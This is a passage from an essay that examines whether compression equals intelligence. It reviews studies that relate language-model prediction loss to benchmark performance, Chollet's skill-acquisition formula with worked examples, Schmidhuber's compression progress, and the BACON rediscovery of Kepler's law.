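Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, plotted several newer coding models in the same way and found no clear relationship instead of a straight line, so they rebuilt the measurements of both compression and performance. They collected 17 million characters of code in nine languages from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, and tested the models on explaining, repairing and reasoning about code as well as writing it. They also gave each model a little extra training on how to format its answers, because some often returned nothing that a program could grade. On one benchmark, this cut a small model's empty answers from 136 to 1.

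With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. In this relationship, each tenth of a bit saved multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. If the factor were 1.2, a score of 20 would rise to 24 and a score of 60 to 72. Xuyang and colleagues think Huang and colleagues saw only a part of the curve that looks straight. The fit was worse for individual kinds of task, and one multilingual benchmark didn't follow the curve at all.

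Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with better prediction on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, rose and then fell, or got worse as models improved at prediction. These results are harder to reconcile with the compression view than a curved but steady relationship between compression and task scores would be.

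They also found that the choice of text used to measure prediction could reverse a comparison between two groups of models trained on different collections of web text. One group was better at answering questions in a conversation than the other group at the same level of prediction on web pages, but worse at the same level of prediction on code. On another benchmark, one study found no link between prediction and performance among models that were all about equally good at prediction, while a study with a wider spread did find one. Correlations look weaker over a narrow range, so a figure like −0.93 partly reflects which models Huang and colleagues picked.

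Prediction error tracks task performance much more closely when developers hold more things constant. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports 130 experiments with a single training recipe and models of up to 17 billion parameters. Prediction error accounted for more than 95% of the variation in benchmark accuracy. A second set of models, trained only on a general collection of web text, did no better than chance on code and mathematics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a still stronger result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this result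 for their own experiments and do not test it separately.

Part of the correlation arises because a larger training budget improves both prediction and task scores. Krajewski and colleagues could predict accuracy directly from the amount of computation spent on training, with an average error of about 2%. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy gave errors above 6%, because the errors of the two steps compounded. Still, the first stage of a language model's training consists entirely of lowering its code length, so whatever the model can do at the end of that stage came from learning to predict.

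An average code length also hides which predictions improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws (2026)* describes a forecasting system that used a model's losses on individual tokens, together with its past accuracy, to predict its scores on 66 tasks. The average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard method that uses the average loss. This fits the objection about the murderer's name, since a few tokens can matter far more to a task than to the total code length. *Damage Predicts Recovery (2026)* reports a similar problem with models that engineers had shrunk to save memory. Ranking the shrunken models by how well they predicted Wikipedia text gave the right order for classifying financial documents, but not for answering questions about numbers. One method of shrinking preserved much of the models' ability to classify but largely destroyed their ability to handle numbers, a difference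 that no single prediction score could show.

Researchers use bits per character or per byte because tokenizers differ, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them (2026)* argues that the tokenizer still affects these measures, contrary to what many assume. Its example is a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. If its tokens are the 256 possible bytes, it needs 8 bits per byte. If it instead has 65,536 tokens averaging four bytes each, it needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. The code really is half as long, but the saving comes from the tokenizer, which is itself a simple compressor, rather than from the network.

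### Training for good answers

The studies above mostly concern base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Developers turn base models into the assistants people use by training them further on examples of helpful replies, on people's preferences between replies, and increasingly, through reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that pass the check more probable. This further training usually raises scores on the tasks it targets, but it tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

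Mahoney's machine that always answers "red" shows why. Prediction rewards a model for matching the full range of what people write, including their mistakes. Training on checked answers rewards it for producing an answer that passes, and once it has found one reliable method, the training doesn't reward it for keeping probability on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox (2025)* reports this effect in mathematics. As reinforcement learning went on, the solutions the base model used to write became less and less probable, whether or not they were correct.

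Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well models compress ordinary text. Their score is the number of bits a model saves per token, minus a fixed amount, divided by the logarithm of the computation it uses. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B scored 0.176 as a base model and 0.160 after further training. If both versions use the same tokenizer and architecture, that means about 2.6 bits per token before and 3.2 after, so ordinary text takes over a fifth more space after the training. ByteDance also released a base model trained without examples of instructions and answers. Including those examples raised some benchmark scores but barely changed the compression score, which was 0.17628 with them and 0.17633 without.

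For scores and prediction measured side by side, the best figures come from *zip2zip++ (2026)*, a paper on speeding up language models by merging their tokens as they run. Adding a stage of training on raw text, before the training on instructions, made the models better at predicting Wikipedia and worse at school mathematics problems. Of the five runs reported, the one with the best mathematics score was the worst predictor:

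| Run | Mathematics problems solved | Bits per byte of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Best at mathematics | 67.8% | 0.729 |
| Worst at mathematics | 60.9% | 0.712 |
| Best at prediction | 64.1% | 0.708 |

These are single runs of an unusual kind of model, and the differences in prediction are small, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because in another experiment in the same paper, training on instructions for four times as long both improved prediction and raised the mathematics score from 62.3% to 67.2%.

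How well a model predicts data early in training seems to indicate how well it could do after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* describes chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, trained first to predict human games, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's loss at the end of the first stage was a good predictor of how well it did on the puzzles. Prediction becomes an unreliable measure when it is tested after the later training. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks (2025)* compared six models before and after they were trained as assistants, using questions about economics. Ranking the base models by how well they predicted text gave much the same order as a benchmark did, but text prediction gave no reliable signal for the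 assistants.

Code length is a good measure of ability among base models trained on similar data, so long as the text being compressed resembles the tasks. It also works on text written after the models were trained, which they can't have memorised. It can't rank an assistant against a base model. If the compression view holds that compressing and being intelligent are the same thing, a good measure isn't enough to support it, because later training can improve one while the other gets worse.

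### Writing the shortest program

A supporter of the compression view could object that these studies measure the wrong sort of compression. Compressing text with a model and an arithmetic coder tests how well the model predicts one token at a time. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs all the data, and an assistant that predicts web pages badly might still be good at finding short programs.

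In 2025, Ori Yoran and colleagues proposed the KoLMogorov Test, in which a model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. Anyone decompressing the data then needs only the program, not a copy of the network. The test also comes closer to what the building view values, since the model has to find a new description of unfamiliar data while its weights stay frozen. Yoran and colleagues used audio, text, DNA and sequences generated by random programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two leading models of 2024, did poorly. Models trained specially on the generated sequences beat earlier methods on those, but most of the gain disappeared on real data. Models that program much better than GPT-4o now exist, so the low scores are out of date, but the test is still relevant.

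SuperARC, a test that Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, combines prediction with writing short descriptions. It estimates the complexity of a short sequence by running a huge number of small programs and counting how often each output appears, a practical method related to Solomonoff's. For longer sequences, it adds up estimates for the parts. In one task, models specialising in time series had to predict the last digit of sequences of 0s and 1s. On sequences with a hidden rule, the best model was right 70% of the time and two others barely 50%, no better than chance. In other tasks, chatbots had to write a formula or a Python script that would reproduce a sequence of numbers. Some of their scripts printed the sequence without compressing it.

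Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that the leading chatbots did better than most others on several tasks, but the newest versions often did worse than the ones they replaced. This decline fits poorly with the view that progress in AI is progress in compression. It might have happened because developers were giving each new version more training on answers, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

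There are reasons to be cautious about the results of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues. They judge predictions against their own method of estimating complexity, and they argue that language models need to be combined with symbolic methods like theirs. They also treat it as a failing that the models' formulas grew longer as the sequences became more complex, but some of that growth is unavoidable. A more complex sequence needs a longer program, and for a truly random sequence the right answer is to print the sequence itself. Several of the chatbots tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024.

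### Sorting the news with gzip

In 2023, Zhiying Jiang and colleagues reported that gzip could sort texts by topic about as well as some trained neural networks. Their method relies on the fact that gzip replaces repeated phrases with short references, so two similar texts take less space compressed together than apart. The distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

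where C is the compressed size and xy is one text followed by the other. If x takes 500 bytes, y takes 600 and the two together take 800, the distance is 300/600, or 0.5. If together they take 1,050, it is 0.92. To label a new article, the program finds the labelled articles closest to it and copies their label. Jiang and colleagues reported that this beat BERT, a well-known language model, on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text, four of them in languages with little training data.

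The comparison was faulty. The program used the two nearest articles, and when their labels disagreed, the scoring code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. This made the results for gzip too high. The software engineer Ken Schutte pointed out the error within days.

Even with fair scoring, gzip is much better at sorting texts than its weak compression of Wikipedia would suggest, which is puzzling if compression and ability are closely linked. The most likely explanation is that sorting articles by topic is easy, because a story about football contains words that a story about inflation doesn't. Juri Opitz checked this by replacing gzip with a simple comparison of which words two texts share. The word comparison did as well or better, and ran faster.

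## The claim that intelligence lies in building the model

Gzip sorted the news well because the task was easy. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's score can mislead even when the task is hard. People who play chess well must be intelligent, because they had to learn the game with abilities that would serve them in many other tasks. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program, whose skill may come from a shortcut its engineers found.

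Chollet describes two ways of giving a machine a skill without making it more intelligent. Engineers can build in what they already know about the task, or they can supply so much training data that it covers something close to every situation the machine will face. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve a question from an IQ test and writes the method down as a program. The program answers the question correctly, but Chollet compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof, which aren't intelligent. The intelligence belongs to the engineer, who could have solved many other problems too.

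On this view, intelligence is a process and skill is its result. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compared using a skill to driving on existing roads, and intelligence to building new ones. He applies the same idea to understanding, which he calls "always self-built" in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The student who learns Kepler's laws in an afternoon would therefore have to reinvent them to some extent.

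In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why a model that has seen almost everything should need to cope with anything new. Chollet replied that many insects have no intelligence at all. He said their genes contain fixed programs that match stimuli to responses, which work very well as long as the environment stays roughly the same, whereas people evolved the ability to learn because their world kept changing. This underrates insects, since bees learn where the good flowers are, but the argument needs only one useful behaviour that is entirely innate, such as a moth diving the first time it hears a bat.

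On this view, the intelligence behind the moth's dive lies in evolution. Chollet notes that evolution, markets and science all fit common definitions of intelligence, and he thinks the only reason people don't call these systems intelligent is that they aren't human enough.

### Making models

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach calls intelligence "the ability to make models" in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Is the universe a computer?* (2022). He had earlier told Danaylov (2018), in *Joscha Bach*, that a model is something that explains information. The general idea is much older. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who described intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

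Bach adds that intelligence is usually used for control. A thermostat works to keep a room at a set temperature but has no model of the future. A system that can also predict the results of its actions can choose among them, and Bach calls such a system an agent.

He considers Chollet's definition close to his own, and sums it up as the ability to design skills rather than use them. He says human intelligence tests don't separate the two, because they always mix seeing new patterns with using practised skills. Defining intelligence as building the model therefore leaves out part of what psychologists measure in people. Chollet leaves that part out on purpose, because he wants tests for machines to exclude abilities that come from practice.

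Chollet asks how efficiently a system learns, while Bach is more interested in what kinds of models it can build. An image classifier can rely on correlations between pixels, but predicting another agent takes something more like a program, because an agent has internal states that change. Bach thinks the pattern puzzles in IQ tests miss the ability to build such models, and that asking children who have never programmed to write programs might reveal more.

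Bach also doesn't share Chollet's doubts about language models. In 2022, he imagined putting GPT-3, then a leading model, into a robot. One module would narrate what the robot sensed, and another would turn GPT-3's continuation of the story into movements. He wasn't sure what would stop this system from being intelligent, apart from faults such as GPT-3 forgetting everything between requests.

### Dividing skill by what it cost

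Chollet turned his definition into a formula:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ probability of C × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill. If the system sometimes fails to reach that skill, the probabilities add up to less than 1, which lowers its score.

The average covers the system's scope, meaning the tasks that it can learn and that somebody values. Each task has a subjective weight, called its value, and a skill level that counts as solving it. Chollet gives weight to tasks that matter to people, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible agent on one absolute scale. A comparison between two systems is fair only if they have the same scope. Otherwise, a system that could learn only one game, but learned it fast, might outscore a person who can learn thousands.

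The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let K(S given b) be the length of the shortest program that prints S given b as input. "Start" is the system before training, and R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | (K(S) − K(S given start)) / K(S) | Share of the solution the system has before training |
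| Experience | Σ (K(S given current state) − K(S given current state and new data)) / K(S), over all training steps | Relevant new information on offer during training |
| Generalization difficulty | K(S given R and start) / K(S) | Share of the solution still missing from R and the starting system |

In the text, Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction that R and the starting system explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. His argument depends on the formula's definition.

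He illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose the point at −0.75 is labeled False and the point at 0.15 is labeled True. The shortest rule that fits is "True if above 0". This rule fails if a third point, at −0.1, is labeled True. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the third point correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

Chollet concludes that the shortest program for the past may discard what the future requires. If so, this is a problem for the compression view, but two data points are weak evidence. Solomonoff's method wouldn't rely on one rule alone, and would also give weight to "True if above −0.3", which is barely longer. And in the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet used the principle that the shortest program generalises best to explain why some neural networks suddenly start to generalise late in training.

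### A hundred games or ten million

Suppose the shortest good program for a simple board game is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start out knowing 200 of those bits and end up playing equally well, A after 100 games and B after 10 million. Each game offers 8 bits of new relevant information. A absorbs all 8, so it learns the missing 800 bits in 100 games. B absorbs only 0.00008 bits per game, and whatever it misses counts as new again the next time. System C knows the whole program from the start. Value and skill are both 1, and no system ever fails.

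| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 100 | 10 million | 0 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.000006 | 0 |

All three play equally well, so they would get the same score on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure, A scores 80,000 times as high as B, and C, which is in the moth's position, scores zero. After ten million games, fewer later situations would be new to B, so its generalization difficulty should really be lower than A's, which would reduce its score further.

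The number of games doesn't matter in itself. If B had learned as fast as A and then played the rest of the ten million games, it would have learned nothing new from the extra games, and the two would have tied.

### Improvement instead of level

Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, also cares more about learning than about what a system already knows. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes rewarding an agent for every bit it saves by finding a shorter way to record everything it has observed.

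An agent that records 1,000 symbols, 010101 and so on, without noticing the pattern uses 1,000 bits. If it then notices the pattern, it can rewrite the record in perhaps 30 bits and earn a reward of 970. The next 1,000 symbols of the pattern add almost no bits to the record and earn almost no reward. The reward depends on how fast the code length is falling, not on how short it is. An agent should therefore get bored both in a dark room, where it can predict everything it sees, and in front of a screen of static, where it can predict nothing, because it can't improve in either place. Newton's law of gravity was progress in this sense, and Einstein made more by explaining small departures from Newton's predictions.

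Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, use the total from the two-part code, bits for the model plus bits for the data, so an agent can't earn a reward by moving the data into the model. They also point out that the original proposal measures progress only after the agent has done the work, which is a practical flaw because an agent choosing what to study needs to know beforehand. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and confirm the pattern by running programs on three very simple kinds of computer.

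Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding compression progress fits the building view better than a measure of compression level does, because a finished compressor makes no progress, however good it is. But he offers it as a theory of curiosity, which he extends to art and jokes, not as a definition of intelligence. It would make a poor definition on its own, because a learner that starts with a terrible model has more bits to save than one that starts with a good model. The first learner could therefore earn more reward while being slower and less capable throughout.

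### Searching for π

The best formal support for the view that intelligence lies in building the model is that finding a program can be vastly harder than running it. Running one of the 52-byte programs that print π takes no insight, even for a million digits. Someone who had the digits and wanted the program could search every string of up to 52 bytes, or 416 bits. There are 2^417 − 1 of these, about 3 × 10¹²⁵. A machine that tested a billion billion every second would need nearly 10⁹⁰ times the current age of the universe to test them all.

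Some of the candidate programs never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying them. The searcher can get round this by running all the candidates in turns, a few steps at a time, and will eventually find one that prints the digits. But some shorter programs may still be running at that point, and the searcher can't know whether one of them will print the same digits. There is no general way to be sure, because it has been proved that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

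Statistics don't help either. As Schmidhuber notes, the digits of π look random, so a simple learner that sees only the last few digits predicts the next one no better than chance. But once somebody proposes a program to generate the digits, it is easy to check by running it and comparing its output with the known digits.

The asymmetry between building a model and running one is real, but it proves less than it seems to. Mathematicians found programs for π by starting from circles, proving formulas and turning the formulas into code, not by searching through strings of bits. The astronomical figure applies to blind search, which people rarely use.

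Running a program can be hard too. Theorists call a string logically deep if its short descriptions take an extremely long time to run. A tiny program can play perfect chess by trying every continuation, but it takes far too long to be useful in a real game.

A task can also be hard without requiring intelligence. Someone who flipped a coin 416 times and happened to get the program for π would have done something nearly impossible, but would have used no intelligence. Critics of the building view argue that an exhaustive search that somehow finished would be as mechanical as running the program it found.

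### Who gets the credit for a frozen model

Chollet explicitly distinguishes the process from its product. He calls a procedure that trains neural networks to play games an "intelligent system" and a finished network a "skill program". By the same reasoning, a language model with frozen weights is a stored skill, or a very large collection of stored skills. The credit for it belongs to whatever built it, which includes the training procedure, the developers and arguably the people who wrote the training text. In the interview with Patel, Chollet said that enlarging such a model makes it more skilful and useful, but not more intelligent.

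The training procedure goes through far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which puts it closer to system B than to system A. So on Chollet's measure, neither the chatbot nor the procedure that produced it is especially intelligent.

But freezing a system's weights doesn't by itself turn it into a stored skill. Another of Chollet's examples of an intelligent system is an engine that looks at the examples in a puzzle and writes a program to solve it. The engine's own code can stay the same from one puzzle to the next, as long as its internal state changes. A frozen language model also has a changing state, made up of its input and the calculations that depend on it. If it reads a few examples and works out a rule it hasn't seen before, it has acquired that rule as a new skill.

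People can learn in this temporary way too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests.

Chollet's case against frozen models therefore depends on the claim that they only retrieve what they already have. In the 2024 interview, he said they were "very much limited to fetching". He has since partly moved away from that view. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the newest version of Chollet's test and lists him among its developers, attributes "non-zero fluid intelligence" to models that reason at length before answering. It adds, however, that their reasoning still depends on how much they know about the subject.

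Evolution built the human ability to learn, so that ability might also seem to be a stored skill. Chollet avoids this conclusion by counting inborn learning strategies as intelligence, because they go on producing new skills. But by that standard a training run could also produce a learner, and some of the intelligence would then belong to the learner, not only to whatever built it.

### What the learner brought with it

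Chollet's formula is accurate only if priors and experience are counted correctly. Patel doubts that people learn as efficiently as Chollet supposes. Nobody learns mathematics from a handful of examples, he says, and children spend years on drills before they reach calculus. He also argues that training on vast amounts of text makes later learning faster, citing Google's Gemini 1.5, which used a dictionary and a grammar book in its input to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

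Chollet agreed that larger models pick up new patterns from fewer examples because they have more building blocks, but he assumed that Gemini was reusing a template from its training. He could also answer with his formula, which counts the parts of Gemini's training that help with the new language as priors. These go in the denominator and lower its score. A human linguist's years of speaking and reading count in the same way, but nobody can calculate the priors for either.

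Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For comparisons with people, he chooses the knowledge that some psychologists think humans are born with: that the world contains lasting objects, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He also says nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors. Taken literally, this rules out every large language model, including those whose results on his own test have since been widely reported.

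Researchers who use the test tend to draw the boundary more narrowly. *PotARCin* (2026) treats the examples in a puzzle as the experience and the rule that the solver infers as the skill. By that measure, a model that solves a puzzle from three examples is highly efficient. If the relevant part of its training also counts as experience, the model may look like system B.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's account of learning strategies. He says that a test shouldn't control for them, since they are part of the intelligence it aims to measure. But the priors term is calculated from the whole initial system, including its learning procedure, so any part of that procedure that makes the solution shorter to describe counts against the learner.

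Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects to the mathematics of generalization difficulty. Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 1/100, because 1 bit is missing from a 100-bit solution. In another programming language, every program might be a million bits longer. The fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so the easy task now has almost the maximum difficulty of 1. Choosing a fixed language avoids this jump, but Gurevich adds that no program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed number of bits.

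The extra million bits distort some comparisons more than others. They raise system A's score from 0.5 to about 1,000, but B's score rises in proportion, so A stays 80,000 times ahead. However, scores no longer differ much between tasks, since 1 missing bit and 500 missing bits now give almost the same result.

Gurevich thinks the formalism is best read as inspiration. Rough comparisons of program length can still be useful. The ARC Prize Foundation used one to check that the games in its newest test were different enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

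### Efficient with what?

Chollet's formula counts only information. Bach objects that it leaves open how an agent should allocate resources and what resources its decisions use. Chollet lists computing time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency but leaves them out of the definition. Leaving them out can reverse a ranking, because a system that needs few examples may need enormous amounts of computation to use them.

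In its newest test, the ARC Prize Foundation measures efficiency by the number of moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game, and calls this an "opinionated decision". Reasoning between moves does not affect the score, so a machine that considered a million possibilities before each move would score the same as a person who saw the answer at once, if both made the same moves.

Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that the ARC Prize contests of 2024 and 2025 ranked entries by skill because the resources used by very different systems are too hard to compare. Chollet had hoped that puzzles nobody could prepare for would make skill a fair proxy for efficiency. Hackett points out that the 2025 winner relied on more and better artificial training data, and concludes that by Chollet's definition it was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner.

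Even if everyone agreed on what to count, efficiency might be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one student masters school algebra in a week and never gets any further, while another takes two years and goes on to prove important theorems. Chollet recommends comparing learners at a level both can reach, which here is school algebra, so the first student would be rated more intelligent. Most people would want a measure of intelligence to give some credit for the theorems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that tests based on the definition may measure a knack for one kind of abstract puzzle.

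*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes a definition that doesn't require learning. Under this definition, a language model with fixed weights and no randomness is intelligent in any domain where it reliably gives correct answers, and the speed at which a system acquires skills is a separate dimension. Much of this dispute is about what the word "intelligence" should mean. Chollet says that his definition isn't the "one true" one and that he wants it to be useful. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about it, Valiant replied that any such model must come with an explanation of what real-world phenomenon it captures.

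Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to handle change. Patel asked him what intelligence would be good for if brute force let machines do everything that seems to require intelligence. Chollet answered that brute force works only while the world stays the same. He gave software development as an example of work full of novelty, and said an employer who had unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would probably notice on the first day.

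That answer looks less convincing now. By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation was describing coding agents as a commercial success that would transform software engineering. It attributed their success to models' wide knowledge of programming and to the ease of checking whether code works. Either programming involves less novelty than Chollet thought, or these models can handle more novelty than he thought.

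## Whether running a model is merely mechanical

A coding agent that fixes a bug is running a model whose weights its developers froze some time earlier. On the building view, the agent shows no intelligence in fixing the bug, however useful the fix is. The argument behind that verdict goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that only follows fixed rules is mechanical.
2. Nothing mechanical is intelligent.
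3. Running a finished model is only following fixed rules.
4. So running a finished model is not intelligent.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Running a language model means multiplying and adding stored numbers in a fixed order, and even the random draw that picks each token follows a rule. The conclusion also sounds right for a pocket calculator working out the length of Mars's year. Chollet draws a similar conclusion about skill in general: "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence". His one exception is the task of acquiring skills across a broad range.

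The argument is weak because it uses "mechanical" in two senses. A process can be mechanical because a device could carry it out step by step without judgement, or because it is routine and runs the same way in every case. Premise 1 is true only in the step-by-step sense, and premise 2 is plausible only in the routine sense. A calculator makes the argument look better than it is because it is mechanical in both senses.

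### Training is a recipe

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is a short algorithm. It measures the model's error, calculates for each parameter which direction of change would reduce the error and how sharply, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats.

Gradient descent can find the exponent in Kepler's third law. Suppose a student guesses that a planet's year is its distance raised to some unknown power b. They measure the error as the average of (ln T − b ln a)² over the six planets Kepler knew, where T is the year and a is the distance, both relative to the Earth's. They start with b = 1 and repeatedly subtract a tenth of the slope of the error from b, which someone who had never heard of planets could do on paper. Each step closes about 30% of the gap to 1.5. The first three steps give 1.15, 1.26 and 1.33, and after 20 steps b is within a thousandth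 of 1.5.

Developers train language models with refined versions of the same loop, applied to billions of parameters. If following fixed rules excludes intelligence, then training a model is no more intelligent than running it. Kepler's discovery may also be mechanical under premises 1 and 2, if his brain obeyed physical laws that a computer could in principle simulate. Chollet can't accept premise 2 in the step-by-step sense, because he counts an engine that writes programs to solve puzzles as an intelligent system, and such an engine follows rules throughout.

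In the late 1970s, Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and colleagues set out to show that scientific discovery is a kind of puzzle-solving that a computer can do. Their programs, called BACON, used a handful of simple heuristics, which *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes as rules that detect constancies and trends in data. If a quantity is constant, the program reports a law. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. The earliest version worked on three imaginary planets:

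| Planet | Distance D | Year P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and the length of its year (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

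People seem to go about the problem in much the same way. Qin and Simon, in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the planets' distances and years without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using search heuristics similar to BACON's. A few fixed rules can find the law, but ten of the 14 people didn't, which shows that the step from the columns to the law isn't trivial.

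### Who chose the columns

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that BACON's programmers had done the hard part before the program started. Kepler had many kinds of data that he could interpret in many ways, while the programmers knew with hindsight which two columns mattered. BACON, they wrote, "works only in a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data" (quoted by Harkness in *Salient Sentence Summary*). *Prediction and Inference* (2024) also argues that Kepler, starting from positions in the sky, had to guess that distance and period were the right variables, guided by a belief in mathematical harmony and by Copernicus's theory, which was then still controversial.

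The historical record mostly supports the critics. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, compared BACON's data with the data Kepler had. BACON's programmers admitted that they had made up the figures for the three imaginary planets to fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used the distances of the six real planets and their speeds, which work out at 4.091 degrees a day for Mercury and 0.033 for Saturn. But these are angles as seen from the Sun, so nobody on Earth can measure them directly, and an astronomer who calculates them already has a Sun-centred model. Heeffer found no table like this in Kepler's book.

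Kepler also took far longer to find the law than the arithmetic required. He worked on Brahe's observations for 17 years, hit on the right proportion on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a calculation error, and came back to it on 15 May. According to Heeffer, Kepler looked for proportions from geometry and music that God might have used, then checked them against the observations. This is nearly the reverse of BACON's procedure. BACON's creators estimated that finding laws in data, the only part of a scientist's work the program did, takes up perhaps 1 to 10% of a scientist's time.

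Heeffer also tried to show that data alone can't pick out the law. The three imaginary planets fit a quadratic just as exactly:

P = (11D² + 85D − 36) / 60

This objection is weaker than it looks. A quadratic has three adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through any three points with different distances and compresses nothing. It also fails for a real planet, giving Mercury a year of about minus nine days. Heeffer's example from optics is better. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy published a table of how much light bends as it enters water. The entries exactly follow the formula r = (33n − n²)/4, where r is the angle in the water in degrees and n is the angle in the air in tens of degrees. The true law involves sines. Somebody had probably smoothed the figures to make the gaps between them shrink evenly, so a program that found the formula would have rediscovered the smoothing rather than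 the law.

Even a formula fitted fairly to genuine data can mislead. The Titius–Bode law, an 18th-century formula, gives the planets' distances from the Sun, as multiples of the Earth's, as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It worked well as far as Uranus but put Neptune at 38.8, when the true figure is about 30. Heeffer concludes that a physical law has to fit into a wider theory, as Kepler's did once Newton had explained it. But Newton's explanation came decades later, and in 1619 Kepler had no more of an explanation for his law than BACON had.

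Defenders of BACON can also reply that other people had already structured Kepler's material, though far less neatly than BACON's. He took the Sun-centred arrangement from Copernicus and the observations from Brahe. A program may also be able to choose the variables.

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, trained a network to predict the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, given only their earlier angles. From the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and go backwards. The network had to reduce each observation to two numbers, and could update them only by adding a fixed amount each week. It learned numbers that were mixtures of the Earth's and Mars's angles as seen from the Sun, which grow steadily. It had switched to a Sun-centred view, as Copernicus did, without being given the new angles. But the data came from a simulation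 with circular orbits, and the researchers had imposed the steady-growth rule that made the Sun's viewpoint the best choice. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) loosened the rule, requiring only that the hidden numbers follow some differential equation, and its network also learned mixtures of the Sun-centred angles.

A network trained on real data can get similar help from its design. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of observed movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. A separate program then searched for a formula matching what the network had learned, and found one equivalent to Newton's law of gravity. But the network had a component designed to compute forces between pairs of bodies, so its design already included Newton's idea of a force.

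Chalmers and colleagues argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so nobody could repair BACON by adding a module that prepares the data. The most direct answer comes from programs that choose variables and laws together. *Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent extracts quantities such as positions from video, another looks for equations relating them, and a third tests the equations on later frames. A fourth reads the results and decides whether to look for better equations or go back and extract different quantities. A partly successful equation can therefore guide the choice of quantities, so choosing quantities and finding equations aren't separate jobs.

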